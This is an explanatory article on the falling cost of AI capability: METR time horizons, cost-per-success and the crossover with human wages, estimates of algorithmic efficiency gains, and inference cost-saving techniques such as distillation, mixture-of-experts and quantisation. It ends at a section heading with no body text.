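# The falling cost of AI capability and when automation becomes cheaper than human labour

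## The two cost trends and the comparison with wages

The cost of an AI capability is what a buyer must pay, at a given date, for a computer system to perform a task to a stated standard. For large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, this cost shows two trends. Tasks that models could already do a year ago quickly get cheaper, but using the best current model on the hardest tasks it can do often costs as much as before, or more. Economists and AI forecasters track both trends because they affect when software will become cheaper than paid labour. That happens only when the full cost of getting an acceptable result from the software, including the cost of mistakes, falls below the cost of having a person do the work.

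### What goes into the bill

A language model costs money to train and to run. During training, the developer feeds it a very large body of text and practice problems and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Researchers measure the size of this effort by training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used, each a single addition or multiplication. Training happens once per model, while inference, which means running the trained model to do a task, costs money with every use. A buyer of AI work pays for inference directly, and for training only through whatever the developer adds to its prices to recover the cost of training.

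Models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Most developers set a price per million tokens and charge several times more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Many recent models write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for that as well. Consumption climbs again with agents, which are models running in a loop with tools: the agent issues a command, reads the result, picks the next step and carries on, perhaps for hundreds of steps. The inference bill for a task is then

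tokens per attempt × price per token × number of attempts.

An agent that uses 2 million tokens per attempt, at an average of $5 per million, costs $10 per attempt, or $30 if it needs three attempts. A price list shows only the price per token, not how many tokens or attempts a task will take. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens, the total bill is 50% higher.

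### How the cost can fall and rise at once

Fixed-capability cost is the lowest cost, on a given date, of reaching a stated level of performance with any model. Frontier cost is the cost of running the best-performing model on that date. People often confuse the two, but they can move far apart. In an invented example, the best model in the first year can reconcile a small firm's monthly accounts but can do nothing more demanding. A year later, a small rival model can do the same job, and a new best model can prepare the firm's full year-end accounts.

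| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reconcile a month's accounts | $10 | $1 |
| Best model, on the hardest job it can do | $10 (a month's accounts) | $40 (year-end accounts) |

The fixed-capability cost of monthly accounts fell by 90% while the frontier cost quadrupled, so a firm that needs only monthly accounts now pays much less, but one that always buys the best model pays more. Year-end accounts had no AI price in the first year because no model could prepare them. Their fixed-capability cost starts at $40 in the second year and can then fall.

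The cost of a fixed level of AI capability falls for three reasons. First, algorithmic efficiency improves as researchers find ways to achieve the same capability with less computation. In the broad sense, this also includes better training data and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Second, better hardware makes each unit of computation cheaper. Third, sellers accept thinner profit margins when they have to compete. Competition is fiercest over open-weight models, because their parameters are public and any company with enough chips can sell access to them.

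The effects of these causes multiply. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation for a task to a third, new chips cut the cost of computation by 30%, and the seller goes from charging twice its costs to 1.25 times. The price falls almost sevenfold, but the cost of providing the service falls only about fourfold. The difference matters for any forecast that extends a price trend, because a seller can give up its margin only once. After that, further price cuts have to come from algorithms and hardware, or the seller loses money on every sale.

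### How METR measures the length of a task

Comparing AI costs with wages requires a common unit for the amount of work in a task, usually the time the task takes a person. The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

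METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear success criterion that a program can check. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that one very slow person cannot raise much. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks. The review *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives an example of a task that takes about eight hours, which is to speed up a Python program by moving its work onto a graphics chip.

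Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the agent's horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* sets how steeply success drops off. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, whatever *β* is. Anyone who needs more reliability has to accept shorter tasks: in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), horizons at 80% success were roughly five times shorter than at 50%. An agent with a ten-hour horizon would, on that pattern, be 80% reliable only on tasks of about two hours.

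METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of ten hours does not mean that the agent works for ten hours. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around the horizon METR first measured for OpenAI's GPT-5, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

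METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with 228 tasks, estimated that models' time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, with a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Early versions of GPT-4 had horizons of about three and a half minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had one of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, which shifted these values somewhat, and by May it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

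METR published a harder set of tests on November 20, 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used it to reassess the public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, though, because few people have been timed on week-long tasks.

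These numbers are more reliable for the trend in time horizons than for their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

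The length of the time horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software and reasoning problems, although both were growing at similar rates. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on the work that OpenAI and Google staff give their own models. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which relies on a separate index of model capability. Even so, a horizon from METR's tidy software tasks is a poor guide to how much of an ordinary job an agent can take over.

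### From hours of work to dollars

An agent's hourly cost is its cost on a task divided by the hours a person would need for the same task. If an agent costs $30 on a task that takes a person three hours, its hourly cost is $10, regardless of how long the agent takes. The cost ratio is the AI cost of a task divided by the human cost, which equals the hourly cost divided by the wage. If the person earns $60 an hour, the human cost is $180 and the cost ratio is one sixth.

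Errors in the human times carry over into both figures. METR thinks its timings probably overstate how long an expert would take, because its contractors start each task without background knowledge, while an employee already knows the code and the people involved. If that employee needs one hour instead of three, the same $30 of computing has an hourly cost of $30 and a cost ratio of one half. People disagree about whether hourly costs have been rising as horizons lengthen. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's view that heavier spending on inference has driven much of the recent progress, and a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

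Cost per success is the expected spending needed to get one correct result, counting failed attempts. If every attempt costs $30 and has an independent 50% chance of success, the buyer needs two attempts on average and pays $60. The uneven pattern of success that METR saw with GPT-5 makes retrying more expensive. If an agent always succeeds at one task, always fails at a second, and succeeds half the time at a third, a buyer who allows up to two $30 attempts at each will on average spend $135 and get 1.75 results, or about $77 per success. Further attempts at the second task only add to the cost, and a person still has to do it.

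### The crossover

The crossover is the point at which the full cost of an accepted AI result equals the human cost. The AI cost includes the computing for the successful attempt and the failed ones. It also includes the review cost (the human time spent checking and correcting AI work before anyone accepts it) and a share of the set-up cost, which covers connecting the agent to the firm's systems, writing its instructions and testing it. The human cost is the wage plus the taxes, benefits and overheads of employing someone.

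In the earlier example, an employee does the three-hour task for $180, and the agent's two attempts cost $60 in total. If an employee paid $60 an hour takes 45 minutes to check each attempt, checking adds $90, and the task's share of the set-up adds $15. The AI result then costs $165, only 8% less than the employee's work, although a single attempt costs one sixth as much. If checking takes an hour per attempt, the total is $195, and the firm does better to keep its employee, at least until computing costs fall by a quarter and the two options cost the same. Even if computing were free, checking and set-up would still cost $135.

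Benchmarks tend to leave out the cost of review, because a program checks the answers at almost no cost. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole, which is how an employer has to judge it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. METR's November tests included designing new AI evaluations, where only an expert can tell good work from bad. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models came much closer than those of a year before. On work like this, review could easily cost more than the computing.

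Forecasters therefore need to separate the date of a capability from the date of its adoption. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. An AI developer might pay $1,000 for an hour of such research, but an insurer will not pay that for an hour of claims processing, however capable the system. If a capability arrives at ten times the human wage and its cost then halves every six months, it becomes cheaper than human labour about twenty months later. Economic models extend this calculation to changing wages and whole occupations. If the capability arrives at a tenth of the wage, computing costs do not delay adoption, but set-up and review still do.

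## Training computation needed for a fixed capability

The best-studied measure of algorithmic efficiency is the training compute developers need to reach a given level of performance. Nearly all researchers find that this amount has fallen fast, but their estimates range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 per year. Some researchers track published models over time. Others retrain old and new designs under the same conditions and find that new algorithms explain much less of the progress than the trends across published models suggest.

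Both groups define progress in roughly the same way. On a graph with training compute along the bottom and capability up the side, each method of building models has a rising curve. A better algorithm or better training data shifts the curve to the left, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. The compute efficiency gain is the size of this shift, so if the old method needs compute *C* for some result and the new one needs *C*/*g*, the gain is *g*. A developer who still uses *C* gets a model as good as the old method would have produced with *g* × *C*, which researchers call the effective compute.

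If the gain is a factor of *r* per year, the compute requirement halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln *r* months, which is 7.6 months for a threefold yearly gain and 3.6 months for a tenfold one. A single halving time applies to all models only if the old and new curves are parallel, so that *g* is the same for small and large models.

### Trends across published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that most later work tries to revise or explain. They gathered results for more than 400 models and had enough information to use 231 of them, from 2012 to 2023. The test was to predict text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. A model's score on such a test is its loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. Their analysis starts from a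 known formula for the loss *L*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as increasing *N* and *D* by a fixed percentage each year. Training compute is about 6*ND*, so the two growth rates add. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

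In the preferred version of the model, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 14 months. That is an almost threefold fall each year. Larger training runs still contributed more than better algorithms to the improvement in scores over the period.

The study covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Developers then teach the model to follow instructions and, in recent systems, to reason at length before answering. This later stage is called post-training, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

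Anson Ho, the study's first author, reviewed the newer estimates in a 2026 survey for Epoch AI's newsletter. One of them, by Aaron Scher, is far higher. Scher measured the capability of models from 2023 to 2025 with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, in steps of five points, Scher selected the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly fall in compute. The weighted average across levels was a 57-fold fall per year, and the median was 16-fold.

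For example, the Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B with about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. About seven and a half months later, its Qwen3-30B-A3B beat that model using about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training, about one-eleventh as much.

The method is fragile, however. Estimated declines for individual capability levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, and some levels had only two or three models to fit a line to. One critic argued that inefficient early models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, had set the starting points too high. Scher removed both, which lowered the average to 44 times a year and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the objection.

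The critic's other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and some test questions leak into the training data. Many later models also reason for longer, which replaces some training compute with inference compute. The critic nevertheless agreed that threefold a year was too low for this kind of progress, and made a forecast for the following year that implied a fall of about 13-fold. Scher's own forecast was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

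Ho's best guess in the survey is that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 10 each year once all training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence shoddy. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models reach top scores on benchmarks too quickly for anyone to track progress on one over many years. Simple comparisons can also give lower numbers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Ho estimates from this a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

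Parker Whitfill pointed out a further weakness in the statistical studies. Ho's method assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given date, but some clearly have better algorithms and data. If the developers with the largest budgets also have the best software, the method attributes some of the gains from that software to compute and so understates progress, whereas it overstates progress if those developers are wasteful. According to Ho, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's own papers estimated.

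### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once some model has reached it. This differs from frontier progress, which is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the best model a developer can build with a given amount of compute.

Catch-up can be much faster because later developers know that the goal is possible, may have read how others reached it, and can train on the outputs of the model they are trying to match. This last method, distillation, reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability but does not help anyone build a model better than the current best. The usual accounts also overstate the saving because they leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

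Catch-up is the relevant kind of progress for the cost of a fixed capability, because it makes no difference to a firm that wants last year's performance for less money whether the saving comes from a new discovery or from imitation. Frontier progress matters more for when AI can first do a job, and a catch-up rate of 16 or 60 times a year cannot be used to predict that date.

### Retraining old designs

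Ho's survey also points to a puzzle. If efficiency improves 10 times a year, the software behind DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, should be about a million times as efficient as the software behind GPT-2, from early 2019, but the two designs do not look different enough to explain such a gain. To find where the gains came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues rebuilt older designs and trained them alongside newer ones in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

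The researchers first changed one component at a time in a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Most of the changes saved less than half of the compute. The savings also overlapped, so the modern design was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older one, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017, at several sizes. An LSTM reads a text one token after another and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can look directly at any earlier token. To match a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At a stricter loss target, it needed 29 times as much. The first version of the paper, which Ho's survey quotes, gave slightly lower figures of 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP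 and 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

The gap widens because the two curves have different slopes. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to *C*^−*a* for transformers and *C*^−*b* for LSTMs, with *a* larger than *b*. The transformer's compute efficiency gain then grows in proportion to *C*^(*a*/*b* − 1). If *a* were 0.10 and *b* were 0.08, which are invented values, a training run 10,000 times larger would have ten times the gain.

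The only other large gain that depended on scale came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Developers following the older rule built models that were too big for the amount of text they had, which wasted little compute in small training runs and more in large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that size, switching from LSTMs to early transformers improves efficiency by a factor of 352, dividing compute better by 3.7, and everything else they counted by about 2.6. The combined gain is roughly 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year since 2012. (The first version of the paper extended the curves to 10^23 FLOP and found 2.23 times a year.) The trend study's rate compounds to about 22,000 times over the same period, which is 6.5 times the gain the experiments explain.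 The two scale-dependent changes, the switch to transformers and the better division of compute, make up 88% of the explained gain on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, much of what looked like steady invention was two old ideas becoming more useful as training runs got bigger. Byrnes (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, in which the field adopts the transformer in 2018 and then changes nothing except model size until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold during that time, Ho's method would count this as tenfold algorithmic progress, although nobody had improved an algorithm. One commenter doubted this because Ho's data include models of many sizes from each year, so the method should find no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size. But the later models in those data are mostly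 also the larger ones, so the two effects are hard to separate.

The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Gundlach and colleagues assume this gives a constant twofold efficiency gain over an ordinary transformer. In a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. The comparison with an LSTM is of little use for estimating the price of AI work, because no company was going to train an LSTM with 10^22 FLOP, so the 352-fold saving did not reduce what any company spent.

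This problem has less effect on measurements of progress over short intervals. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies probably compare new methods with those of a few months earlier, when training runs were not much smaller.

If the gains do depend on scale, smaller training runs benefit less. A developer working at 10^16 FLOP would have gained only a factor of about 20 from ten years of algorithmic progress, less than the factor of 32 from better chips under Moore's law. Algorithmic progress would also slow if shortages of power or chips held back the growth of training runs.

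These results all come from small experiments. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that the curves for LSTMs stop below 10^17 FLOP, so the conclusions about 2023 require extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers well and far less effort on LSTMs, which may make LSTMs look worse than they are. The finding that single changes help little is more reliable than the figure of 352.

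### The contribution of better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test training data, which may account for most of the reduction in compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one openly published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. Losses on different texts are hard to compare, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP of training, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

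In 2019, the training text consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, about 9 billion tokens. By 2025, the collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained separate models to choose the most useful pages. Patel and Han suspect that this selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well. They also think their comparison undervalues work on model design, much of which made very large training runs possible.

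Byrnes, who claims no expertise in the field, arrives at a similar division from published sources. He estimates that all improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 amount to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer itself and the corrected split between model size and data. Engineering work that gets more out of a particular chip can save a lot, but the savings are limited because a chip cannot run beyond its full capacity. Better data add further gains, as do changes that efficiency figures do not capture, such as the ability to handle long documents.

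As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, against about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold reduction could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses that fit the total. If they are about right, better algorithms and data together cut the computation needed 40-fold in seven years.

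Commenters objected that Byrnes relied on a study of only a few changes, while recent Chinese models combine dozens of others. One of these, a new training method called Muon, may by itself halve the training computation needed. Members of Gundlach's team replied that these innovations fell outside their study, which ends in 2023.

Byrnes also doubts a figure from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that the figure counts some gains twice. For example, a company might buy more chips, find that it can use only 40% of their capacity instead of its previous 60%, and then get back to 60%. It might record that recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, even though the count of new chips already includes it.

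Expressed as yearly rates, the estimates differ less than the totals suggest, with one exception:

| Estimate | Years | Measure of capability | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Predicting text | about 3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, against an LSTM | 2012–2023 | Predicting text | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han, data and models combined | 2019–2025 | Easy benchmarks | 1.9 times |
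| Byrnes, nanochat without hardware and engineering | 2019–2026 | Reasoning and knowledge tests | 1.7 times |
| Scher, in Epoch AI's survey | 2023–2025 | Index of ten benchmarks | 16 to 57 times |

Scher's estimate is the only one of the five that includes much post-training. It also covers the most recent models, measures catch-up, and leaves out the computation used for long reasoning. Ho leans towards better data as the explanation for the latest gains, because capabilities improved over the year before the survey although training compute grew little. Gains that depend on larger training runs cannot explain that improvement.

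### OpenAI's pretraining record

AI companies know far more about their own progress than outsiders can reconstruct. In November 2026, OpenAI published its pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5 in a post titled *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use this measure, which it calls log-perplexity, to agree on safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics.

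Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. The formula for the loss makes this more surprising, because each further reduction should take a larger multiple of compute than the last. If the formula still holds, the logarithm of effective compute must have grown more than seven times as fast after February 2026 as before.

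That growth doesn't necessarily come from better algorithms, because the chart plots loss against release date, and larger training runs also lower loss. A forum user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of unused computing power to draw on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise sees little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and a steep fall from GPT-5.3 onwards. If gw is right, the average fall over the whole period, roughly 0.04 a year from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, is a better guide to the future than the fall over the last few months.

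The break could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens with GPT-4o, which can affect the scores, and that the code sample is small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement itself, though Mowshowitz doubts it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in December that two broad capability indices show no matching break. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how much models gain from writing more tokens.

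Pretraining loss does not capture the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models. Their pretraining losses were about equal, but they scored 127 and 149 respectively on an index of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI, makes the same general point that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

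Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models, with an interval from 35% to 75%. Studies that measure capability by loss, including those of Ho and of Gundlach, would therefore miss about half of the recent progress in open-weight models. This may not hold for the leading closed models, but it partly explains why Scher found a much higher rate using benchmark scores.

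### From training to the user's bill

Customers pay for inference, so they benefit from training efficiency mainly when it lets developers use smaller models. For each token, an ordinary transformer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A model with a tenth of the parameters therefore needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic to generate the same text.

Better software reduces the arithmetic per token by a smaller factor than it reduces training compute. Developers who want the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute increase model size and training data in equal proportion, so the best model size grows with the square root of compute. If better software cuts the training compute for some capability ninefold, the developer can train a model a third as large on a third as much text, which cuts the arithmetic per token threefold. If the training compute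 needed fell threefold each year, the arithmetic per token would fall by a factor of only about 1.7 a year.

Developers can lower the cost of each use of a model by making it smaller than the training budget alone would suggest and training it on much more text, though this raises the one-time cost of training. Patel and Han report that, largely for this reason, developers train the leading models on up to 100 times more data than the cheapest training plan would call for. Distillation also improves small models, and Byrnes considers it the main cause of the threefold yearly fall in inference costs that other researchers derive from prices.

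Even a large reduction in computation per token may not lower the customer's bill. The older of the two Qwen models uses all of its 72 billion parameters for every token, while the newer one uses only about 3 billion, so it does about 24 times less arithmetic per token. Yet Scher estimates that running the full set of benchmarks cost about $3.40 with the older model and $38 with the newer one. The newer model reasons before it answers and wrote 60 million tokens, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, and sellers charged slightly more per token for it.

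## Techniques that make a model cheaper to run

A model's operator pays for the time its chips spend on each token. The chips do arithmetic and fetch data from memory, which is often slower. Most techniques for cheaper inference shorten only one of these steps, so how much they save depends on which step takes longer to begin with.

### The cost of one token

Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, combined this figure with the speed of chip memory to estimate the lowest cost of serving a model. Leaving aside communication between chips, the chip time per token is roughly the larger of

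2*N*/*C* and (*W*/*b* + *K*)/*M*.

The first expression represents the arithmetic, where *N* is the number of active parameters and *C* is the number of operations the chip performs per second. The second represents fetching data from memory, where *M* is the number of bytes the memory delivers per second, *W* is the size of the model's weights (its parameters) in bytes, and *K* is the size of the stored context. The stored context, usually called the KV cache, holds numbers the model has computed for every earlier token, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. Only the larger expression counts because a chip can compute and fetch at the same time.

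The letter *b* is the batch size, the number of requests the chip handles together. Batching saves money because the chip fetches the weights once for the whole batch. For a model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each, running on Nvidia H100 chips that rent for $2 an hour, fetching the weights for a single request costs about $23 per million tokens. With 300 requests in the batch, this falls to 8 cents, which is also the cost of the arithmetic, so larger batches save nothing more.

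Real services cost more than this, partly because users want fast answers. To generate text quickly for each user, an operator has to process requests in small batches and spread the model over many chips, which then spend time waiting for one another. In *The Inference Engineering Pareto Atlas*, Tumkur, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured 54 set-ups of a 7-billion-parameter model and simulated others. The cheapest recommended set-up cost $0.106 per million tokens, while the one for the fastest responses cost $4.62, with almost the same accuracy.

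Long texts also limit batching, because each user's context is stored separately. The first language model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, needed about 390 kilobytes per token. At 100,000 tokens, one user's context would take up 39 gigabytes, almost half the memory of an H100.

### Fewer parameters per token

Distillation reduces *N*. In its simplest form, a small "student" model learns to reproduce good solutions from a large "teacher" model. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and learns to match the probabilities the teacher would assign to each possible next token. The student therefore also learns what to do after its own mistakes, which might never appear in the teacher's solutions.

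DeepSeek also uses distillation to combine models trained separately in areas such as mathematics and coding into a single model (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Its V4.1-Flash model, released in September, had more than 40 teachers (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). It uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes, against 49 billion for the earlier V4-Pro, yet it solved 74.2% of the tasks in the coding benchmark DeepSWE, compared with 62.7% for V4-Pro. Distillation explains only part of this result, since the two models were already about equal before post-training. DeepSeek credits better training data for much of V4.1-Flash's performance at that earlier stage.

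Both are mixture-of-experts models. In most of their layers, a small router sends each token to a few of many blocks, or experts, so only some of the model's parameters are active for any one token. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models to measure how much computation this saves. One with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, matched the performance of an ordinary "dense" model of 6.1 billion trained on the same trillion tokens, while using less than a seventh of the computation. The advantage grew as the share of active experts fell and as the amount of training computation rose.

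Memory use does not fall in the same way. The mixture-of-experts model in this test takes up almost three times as much memory as the dense one, and different requests need different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32, a batch of 32 requests will need 64% of the experts on average, by Erdil's formula. Each expert the chip fetches is then used for only about 1.6 requests, whereas a dense model's weights are used for all 32. *The qs Inequality* (2026) argues that a dense model of equal quality can therefore be cheaper to run on long texts, where the stored context keeps batches small. V4-Pro has 33 times as many parameters as it uses per token, so it needs a batch about 33 times larger than a dense model does before arithmetic becomes the limit, and only a seller with heavy traffic can fill such batches.

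### Less data to fetch

Quantisation means storing numbers with fewer bits, which shrinks *W* or *K*. Tumkur and colleagues found that going from 16-bit to 8-bit weights cut the time per token to 61–65% of the original on all three types of chip tested. The model kept 99.4% of its score on 200 school mathematics problems. With 4-bit weights, the time fell to 34% on the cheapest chip but only to 53% on the H100, and the score dropped by 5.9%, mostly because of badly formatted answers. With a simple 8-bit version of the stored context, the model ran at normal speed but got all 200 problems wrong.

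Lower precision does not always speed up arithmetic. DeepSeek stores V4's experts in 4 bits, but current chips multiply 4-bit numbers by 8-bit ones no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. Removing too many bits also makes a model perform worse. In *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), reducing Mixtral's experts from 16 bits to 3 lowered the model's average score on eight tests from 72.7 to 70.9. At 2 bits, the score was 58.7, or 62.6 with a method that gives important experts more bits.

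Handling stored context more efficiently saves more. An ordinary transformer compares each new token with every earlier one. In DeepSeek's sparse attention, the model merges neighbouring tokens into single entries, quickly scores the entries for relevance, and uses only the highest-scoring ones and the most recent text. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the context storage that its predecessor V3.2 needed, although it has more active parameters.

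V4.1-Flash also shares stored context between layers and rounds most of it to 4-bit values. DeepSeek trained the model with this rounding, and quality hardly suffered. The main store takes 890 bytes per token, so 100,000 tokens need 89 megabytes, compared with 39 gigabytes for DeepSeek's first model. Extending the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the arithmetic per token by only a quarter. DeepSeek warns that the selection step could still miss relevant text in situations it has not tested.

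Compressing a model's stored context also leaves room in memory for larger batches. In *ResidualQuant* (2026), this let one consumer graphics card running a small model serve 70 requests at once instead of 15.

Prompt caching avoids processing the same text twice. An agent usually sends its whole history back to the model at every step, and without caching the model processes all of it again. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes 2.55 million tokens in total without caching, but only the 100,000 new ones if the seller stores the context between steps. The old tokens still cost the seller money, because it has to keep them on disk or in memory, load them again, and have the model attend to them. V4.1-Flash needs about an eighth as much space for stored context as the earlier V4-Flash. It also processes input with 8 billion active parameters, half as many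 as it uses to generate output.

### Drafting and checking

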